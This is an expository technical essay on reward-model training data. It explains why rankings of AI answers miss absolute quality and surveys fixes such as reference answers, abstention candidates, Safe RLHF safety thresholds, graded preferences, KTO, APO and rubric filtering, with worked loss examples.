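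WMT brought scores back in 2016 with a method called direct assessment, which had replaced ranking by 2017, according to *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018). An evaluator sees one translation and moves a slider to rate its absolute quality from 0 to 100. *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (2022) attributes the change to the number of comparisons, which grows with the square of the number of systems. Going from 10 systems to 20 raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190 but only doubles the number of scores.

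When WMT switched from relative ranking to direct assessment, it gained a measure of absolute quality and lost little information about the order of the systems. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) cites a correlation of more than 0.9 between the results of the two methods. But WMT averages many judgements to compare whole systems, whereas training depends on labels for individual answers. Song and colleagues report that direct assessment is reliable when each item gets 15 or more judgements, far more than a project normally collects for an AI answer.

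Direct assessment became less useful as translation systems improved, because it placed some high-quality human translations below machine output. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) compares the WMT scores for 2020 with Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a method in which professional translators mark each error. The two correlated poorly, and only MQM put the human translations first by a large margin. Some of the improvement may have come from using professionals, since crowdworkers had given the WMT scores for Chinese to English.

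WMT adopted MQM in 2021. *Remedy* (2025) lists four methods that WMT used between 2022 and 2024, none of which is a ranking: MQM, direct assessment, another scoring method called scalar quality metrics, and error span analysis, in which evaluators mark the faulty stretches of text.

WMT's problems with direct assessment arose with very good translations, so they aren't direct evidence about poor ones. But marking errors gives evaluators something definite to look for, and it shows both how the translations rank and how good each one is. For example, the marks can show that the best of five translations still has six serious errors and so isn't good enough.

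## Methods that add an absolute judgement to a ranking

Marking every error takes skilled labellers a long time. Developers can instead keep the ranking and add a quicker absolute judgement, or change how training treats an answer that won its comparison but isn't good.

### Reference answers

One possible anchor is an answer of known quality. Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues used a single shift to set the average reward of human-written answers to 0. A positive reward can then mislead, because it seems to mean that an answer is better than a typical human one. The next table gives an example in which the human-written answers have an average raw reward of 3.

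| Prompt and answer | Raw reward | After subtracting 3 | After subtracting the human answer to the same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax appeal, human-written | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Tax appeal, model's best | 4 | 1 | −1 |
| Recipe, human-written | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Recipe, model's best | 2 | −1 | 1 |

The model's tax answer is worse than the human-written one and its recipe is better, but the single shift makes the tax answer look good and the recipe look bad. Subtracting the score of each prompt's own human-written answer gives the right signs, because any amount added to the scores of all the answers to one prompt cancels.

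This requires a reference answer for every prompt, and labellers have to rank it alongside the model's answers. Otherwise the reward model's estimate of the gap between the reference and the model's answers isn't based on a direct comparison. Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons already included the summary written by each post's author, so their data contained some of this information. References also vary in quality, and an answer can beat a careless one and still be poor. Edited answers like those Meta collected for Llama 3 could be better references if labellers had to keep editing each answer until it was acceptable.

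### Abstention as a candidate

A refusal to answer can also be a reference, and it takes almost no effort to write. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) used refusals in training data for a legal assistant that answers from retrieved documents. They combined each of 100 questions on the criminal law of Victoria, Australia, with six sets of documents, three of which contained the passage needed to answer it. Four language models answered each question with each set, which produced 2,400 answers and 3,600 pairs.

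Franzone and colleagues had an AI judge mark whether each answer attempted a reply or abstained, and mark the attempts for faithfulness to the documents, correctness and completeness. When the passage was missing, an abstention beat any attempt, and nothing else counted. They kept 1,220 pairs and discarded the rest as ties.

If one of the four models abstained when the passage was missing, its answer ranked above the other three, which were recorded as worse than no answer. But if none abstained, all four answers tied and the rule dropped the set, even though every answer in it was bad. Adding a standard refusal to every set would keep these cases.

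Refusals also tend to be short, so a reward model may learn to prefer short answers instead of justified refusals. Franzone and colleagues found that balancing answer lengths made a large difference. Their best combination of length-balanced legal data and general data raised accuracy on legal test pairs by up to 25.6 percentage points compared with the untrained model.

Abstention is a low standard, because an answer can be more useful than "I don't know" and still be poor. The standard also varies with the prompt, since a wrong legal deadline can do more damage than a clumsy summary. Such a standard is appropriate when a system has to decide whether to answer, but it is a poor way to choose examples to imitate.

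### A threshold between safe and unsafe

A developer can also set a threshold without writing a reference answer. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) did this for safety in *Safe RLHF*. Their labellers first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, and an answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. The labellers then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

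The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels together trained a "cost model", which gives more harmful answers a higher number. For a pair in which answer w is more harmful than answer l, its loss is

−ln σ(C_w − C_l) − ln σ(s_w · C_w) − ln σ(s_l · C_l),

where C is an answer's cost, s is +1 if the labeller marked it unsafe and −1 if safe, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss. The other two are small when unsafe answers have positive costs and safe answers have negative ones.

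Suppose both answers are unsafe and have costs of 2 and 1. The comparison contributes 0.31 to the loss and the two labels contribute 0.13 and 0.31, for a total of 0.75. If the cost model lowers both costs by 3, to −1 and −2, the comparison still contributes 0.31, but the labels now contribute 1.31 and 2.13, and the total rises to 3.75. The labels therefore penalise a shift that leaves the ranking unchanged.

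Dai and colleagues point out that this is still a Bradley-Terry model. It behaves as if every set contained one more answer, exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, with a cost fixed at 0. Marking an answer unsafe means ranking it as more harmful than this imaginary answer. Nobody has to write the imaginary answer, because the loss uses only its cost.

Training then relies on the zero point, which rankings alone could not provide. The algorithm trains the language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost below a limit. It gives safety more weight when the average is above that limit and less when it is below.

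Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B in three rounds, with fresh labels in each. According to their labellers, the share of harmful answers to test prompts fell from 53.1 to 2.5 per cent. That drop reflects the whole method, including new adversarial prompts. Two other comparisons, both judged by GPT-4, are more informative about the threshold. Replacing the cost model with an ordinary safety classifier made the trained model much less harmless, so the rankings contributed something beyond the labels. Adding helpfulness and safety scores using a fixed weight also worked less well, at all seven weights they tried.

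#### Whether comparisons drown out the labels

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue that rankings can outweigh the safety labels. Five answers produce ten comparisons but only five labels. Even if all five answers are safe, the least safe one loses four comparisons on safety, which could push its cost above 0.

The size of this effect depends on how often the loss counts each label. Suppose all five costs start at 0 and training can adjust each one separately. The four comparisons involving the most harmful answer each push its cost up with a strength of 0.5. Its label pushes the cost down with a strength of 0.5 each time the loss counts it. If the loss counts the label once, the cost rises above 0. The loss in *Safe RLHF* includes both labels in every pair, so it counts this answer's label four times and the pushes balance at first. As the other answers'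 costs fall, the comparisons push less, and this answer's cost falls too. The objection is therefore strongest for projects that count each label only once.

Pandit and colleagues also give examples of the cost model's mistakes. In one, a novelist asked how a character might pick a lock, and the model assigned a cost of 0.80, on the unsafe side, to a harmless reply suggesting a locksmith. They blame the model's sensitivity to words such as "lock picking" and "dangerous". A threshold in the labels doesn't guarantee that the trained model will put new answers on the right side of it.

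Pandit and colleagues' cost model learns only from safe-or-unsafe labels, and they report that it agrees with human safety judgements about 92 per cent of the time. Human evaluators preferred the language model trained with it in about 60 per cent of comparisons. These results seem to contradict Dai and colleagues' finding that a classifier alone works less well. But Pandit and colleagues also changed the data and the training algorithm, so we can't tell from the two results whether the rankings help. With labels alone, a developer has no direct evidence about which of two unsafe answers is worse.

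#### The same idea in Llama 2 and in surveys

Meta added a similar term for the safety label to the loss for Llama 2's safety reward model, and reported that it made the model better at recognising unsafe answers. Both answers were unsafe in 35 per cent of pairs, and this term was the only part of the loss that took that into account.

Market researchers use a version that takes less work. In a MaxDiff survey, people see a few items at a time and pick the best and the worst, which gives only relative information. Anchored MaxDiff adds a question after each set, such as whether all, some or none of the items are important. "None" places every item below an imaginary borderline item, and "all" places every item above it. "Some" places the best item above it and the worst below it, but doesn't show where the others fall.

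For the four tax answers, a labeller could rank A first and then say that none is acceptable. This adds one question per set, compared with four if the labeller judges each answer separately. When every answer in a set is bad, that one question is enough to mark them all as unacceptable.

### Scores alongside rankings

A threshold separates good from bad answers but doesn't show how bad a bad one is. To measure that, researchers can collect scores as well as rankings, as Wang and colleagues did for HelpSteer2, with three to five labellers for each pair of answers.

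The two kinds of label agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in helpfulness scores and the strength of the preference. Bansal and colleagues found much weaker agreement, probably because the HelpSteer2 labellers scored both answers just before comparing them, and because Wang and colleagues averaged the labels and removed outliers. The rankings still added information, since labellers consistently preferred one answer in 45.5 per cent of the pairs with equal scores.

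Wang and colleagues trained a combined reward model on the helpfulness scores first and then on the comparisons, counting stronger preferences more heavily. After they extrapolated the change in its weights beyond the end of the second stage, it scored 94.1 on RewardBench, the best of more than 140 models on 1 October 2024. In November, Liu and colleagues described a different model as first on the leaderboard. The benchmark's developers released a harder version in 2025, so a score of 94.1 on the original is no longer a useful measure of the state of the art.

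Training on comparisons improved the combined model's ranking of answers but did not keep its rewards on the original scale. The model trained only on scores typically gives numbers between 0 (not helpful) and 4 (perfectly helpful). After the second stage, the rewards for RewardBench answers ranged from −33.5 to 2.7. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend the score-trained model for filtering data by an absolute cut-off and the combined model for reinforcement learning. A developer who needs to do both has to keep both models or include the scores in the loss throughout training.

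#### Graded and tied preferences

Graded preferences take less work to collect than separate scores, but they measure how much better one answer is than the other, not how good either one is. Liu and colleagues convert each grade into the share of people who would prefer the first answer. "Slightly better" might become 80 per cent, and a tie becomes 50 per cent. The reward model then learns a score gap that matches the share, which is 1.39 for 80 per cent and 0 for a tie. With only "better" and "worse" as labels, training on a single pair always pushes towards a larger gap.

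The next table shows how often two small reward models chose the better answer on RewardBench.

| Labels used in training | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Better or worse | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Better, tied or worse | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five grades | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact share of people | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the improvement came from adding the tie. But Liu and colleagues generated all the labels from another reward model and assumed that the grades are right on average. Real labellers may use "slightly better" much less consistently.

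When every pair in the training data was a tie, both models did no better than guessing, because a reward model can fit that data perfectly by giving every answer the same reward. If labellers marked each tie as "both good" or "both bad", the developer could add the threshold terms from Dai's loss.

#### Ratings used only for their order

Another method, R4, collects ratings but uses only their order. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) present it for robots in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*. They object to comparisons because a person who sees two poor attempts can at most call them equal.

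In R4, people rate each attempt separately, for example as bad, neutral or good. At each training step, the algorithm takes one attempt from each class and ranks them by predicted reward. The loss is the mean squared difference between each attempt's rank and its class. If the classes are 1, 2 and 0 and the predicted ranks are 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. The algorithm uses a smooth approximation of ranking so that training can adjust the rewards gradually.

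The algorithm compares attempts from the whole dataset, so the ratings rank them across situations. Applied to AI answers, the same procedure could compare a bad tax answer with a good recipe, and the reward model could no longer freely shift all of one prompt's rewards up or down. The procedure would also not assume that the step from 1 to 2 equals the step from 6 to 7. But it would carry over every difference between lenient and harsh labellers, and Kharyal and colleagues' proofs assume that the ratings contain no errors.

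R4 lets raters use finer classes at the bottom of the scale early in training, when most attempts are bad. With these classes, a labeller who gave tax answers B, C and D the same score of 1 could have separated them. Once better attempts appear, the algorithm merges the finer classes into one low class.

In tests on simulated robots, R4 matched or outperformed existing methods based on ratings or preferences. It also outperformed an earlier rating method in a study with people, even though participants' ratings varied substantially. Kharyal and colleagues cite earlier work in which people found rating easier than comparing, while Casper and colleagues report the opposite for scores. Watching a robot walk is very different from checking a tax answer, so findings from one task may not apply to the other.

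### Training rules that take the level into account

Absolute labels can also replace pairs altogether. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, introduced in *KTO* (2024), trains a language model on single answers that people have marked as desirable or undesirable. Let r be the log-ratio of probabilities that DPO uses, without its constant multiplier. *SLIME* (2026) gives the loss as

- λ_D · (1 − σ(β(r − z₀))) for a desirable answer
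- λ_U · σ(β(r − z₀)) for an undesirable answer

Here z₀ is a reference point that reflects how far the model as a whole has moved from the reference copy, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to r. Training raises the probability of desirable answers and lowers that of undesirable ones. The weights λ_D and λ_U compensate for unequal numbers of desirable and undesirable answers. If only one answer in ten is desirable, the developer can give desirable answers nine times the weight of undesirable ones.

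Given the four poor tax answers, all marked undesirable, KTO would never push the model towards A just because A is the best of them. But it would initially push the model away from A and D equally hard, so it can't learn whether inventing a source is better or worse than telling the user to ignore the bill. In the paper that introduced it, KTO did as well as or better than preference-based methods. This is good evidence that yes-or-no labels are a workable signal, but not that they work in the specific case where every answer in a set has the same label.

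#### Anchored preference optimisation

Anchored preference optimisation (APO) keeps the pairs and lets the developer choose whether training should raise or lower the probability of the chosen answer. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024), D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues imagine a model whose answers usually deserve 9 out of 10, trained on pairs in which the chosen answer deserves 8 and the rejected one 6. Raising the probability of the chosen answer could make this model worse. They estimate that about 80 per cent of the chosen answers in the UltraFeedback dataset came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model they were training.

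They propose two losses. With r_w and r_l for the chosen and rejected answers' log-ratios, each multiplied by β as in DPO, these are

- APO-zero: −σ(r_w) + σ(r_l)
- APO-down: σ(r_w) − σ(r_w − r_l)

APO-zero raises the chosen answer and lowers the rejected one. APO-down lowers both, but lowers the rejected one more.

At the start of training, both log-ratios are 0. APO-zero pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected one down with equal strength, 0.25 each. APO-down also pushes the rejected answer down with a strength of 0.25, but at first it does not move the chosen one, because its two terms cancel. Once the rejected answer's log-ratio has fallen to −2, the terms no longer fully cancel, and APO-down pushes the chosen answer down too, with a strength of about 0.15. With APO-down, the model therefore learns that A is better than D and that it should write neither.

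The choice between the two losses is a coarse absolute judgement. A developer only has to judge whether the chosen answers are generally better than what the model already writes, and can do this once for a whole dataset. If the chosen answers are better for some prompts but not for others, either loss will be wrong for part of the data.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four datasets of 32,000 prompts each. One of the APO losses gave the best result on every dataset, ahead of DPO, KTO and SFT. But the best model learned from answers that GPT-4-Turbo had revised to improve them, so its gain of 7.65 per cent on the MixEval-Hard benchmark doesn't show how well APO works when the chosen answers are poor. Geng and colleagues' experiments show that ordinary DPO can improve a model even when the chosen answers are weaker than the model's own, so APO's explicit control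 is helpful but not always necessary.

An anchor can do harm if it doesn't suit the quality of the chosen answers. *mDPO* (2024), a method for models that read images, adds a term that keeps the chosen answer's reward above a set value, on the grounds that chosen answers are often of high quality. If the chosen answer is only the least bad, this term would work against the aim of APO-down. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) similarly describes APO-zero as meant for chosen answers that are desirable examples. In reinforcement learning, CoRPO's correctness threshold has a role like APO-down's because it gives every failed answer a negative advantage.

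### Filtering out poor chosen answers

The most cautious option is to train only on pairs whose chosen answer passes a minimum standard. Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) did this for a model that answers questions about images, in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*. Other AI models wrote a checklist of essential and additional criteria for each question. A judge model scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on every criterion three times, and Yu and colleagues used the median.

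A chosen answer had to get full marks on the essential criteria, with at most one partial mark. A rejected answer had to fail an essential criterion or get partial marks on at least two. The two total scores also had to differ by a minimum amount. When Yu and colleagues dropped the standards for chosen and rejected answers together, the trained model's average score on their own benchmark fell from 61.01 to 58.36. The result doesn't show how much of the loss came from poor chosen answers and how much from rejected answers that weren't clearly bad.

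The content of the absolute standard also matters, because training with a crude one can be worse than no training. When Yu and colleagues selected training pairs by outcome instead of by the checklist, the model's average on three image tasks fell from 81.14 to 75.82. Selecting pairs by the checklist raised it to 82.69.

Filtering also discards the sets with no good answer, including any information in their rankings. Yu and colleagues reduced this loss by sampling 32 answers per question. If a model answers a question well 5 per cent of the time, the chance of getting at least one good answer is 81 per cent with 32 samples, but only 19 per cent with four. Questions the model can never answer well still drop out of the data, however many answers it generates.

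### Whether a yes-or-no question is more reliable than a score

All these methods, except simply including a reference answer in the ranking, require labellers to make absolute judgements, which developers turned to rankings to avoid. If labellers can't agree whether an answer deserves a 2 or a 4, they may not agree whether it is acceptable either.

A single threshold leaves less room for disagreement than scores do. The lenient labeller scored the four tax answers 4, 3, 3 and 2, and the harsh one scored them 2, 1, 1 and 1, so they disagreed on every score. But if an acceptable answer needs at least a 5, both reject all four. With a threshold of 4, they disagree only about A. With a threshold of 2, they disagree about B, C and D.

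Agreement between labellers therefore depends on how far the answers are from the threshold. Suppose the lenient labeller scored the four good answers 7, 6, 6 and 5, and the harsh labeller scored each one two points lower, at 5, 4, 4 and 3. With a threshold of 5, they would disagree about three of the four, although they agreed about every poor answer. A yes-or-no question works badly on mediocre answers and best on clearly bad ones, which are also the ones a developer most needs to identify.

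No published experiment seems to have asked the same people for both a yes-or-no judgement and a seven-point score on the same poor answers. Some indirect evidence comes from how well models learn to reproduce each kind of label. On data from all three rounds, Dai and colleagues' cost model matched the safety label 86 per cent of the time but the harmlessness ranking only 70 per cent. A model could not predict random labels this well, so labellers must have applied the safety threshold fairly consistently. But many of the comparisons were probably between answers that were about equally safe, which would make the ranking harder to predict. Labellers also had 14 written categories of harm to guide their safety judgements, and a project that asks whether answers are "acceptable" would have to write its own criteria to give similar guidance.

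People agree much less when the standard is vaguer. The PairPref annotators often disagreed about whether a set contained an acceptable reply, and Chatbot Arena voters became harsher over time. Yes-or-no judgements can therefore vary between people and drift, as scores can.

Finer scores can also be reliable. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.79 for HelpSteer2's five-point helpfulness scores. For the preferences, it was only 0.49 at first and rose to 0.88 after Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar labels for each pair and removed the pairs with large disagreements or no clear winner. The final figure shows that several labellers per answer and strict checks can matter more than the format. It isn't evidence that comparing was easier than scoring, because removing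 disagreement raises any measure of agreement.

Asking specific questions about each answer may also help. Franzone and colleagues had four AI judges label every legal answer on attempt, faithfulness, correctness and completeness. When they rebuilt the preference pairs from the other judges' labels, 91.7 per cent kept the same winner and 1.2 per cent reversed. Absolute labels can produce a stable order, at least when AI judges apply narrow categories. Judges that make the same mistakes would also agree, so agreement doesn't prove that the labels were right.

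#### Keeping disagreement out of the order

Even an unreliable threshold does limited damage if it is used only to set the answers' absolute level, while the ranking determines their order. Whether the two roles stay separate depends on who gives the labels and how much weight the labels have.

Suppose a reward above 0 means that an answer is acceptable, and a reward model learns from one comparison in which A beats D. A harsh labeller has marked A unacceptable, and a lenient one has marked D acceptable. If the loss gives both labels full weight, as Dai's does within each pair, the best fit is a reward of 0 for both answers, so the labels cancel the comparison. At half weight, the best fit puts A ahead of D by 0.84. Giving the labels more weight, as Pandit and colleagues' objection would imply, can therefore weaken what the model learns from comparisons when labellers apply the threshold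 differently.

A labeller's ranking and acceptability judgements can't contradict each other if the same person ranks the set and draws the line within it, as in anchored MaxDiff. A labeller who ranks A above D and calls D acceptable has to call A acceptable as well. A harsh labeller may still draw the line too high, but this changes which answers count as acceptable without changing their order. The mistake would therefore not affect a method that uses no threshold, such as ordinary DPO. It would matter for filtering, for choosing examples to imitate and for deciding whether to answer at all. For these uses, a few more labellers per set could check the line without ranking the answers again.
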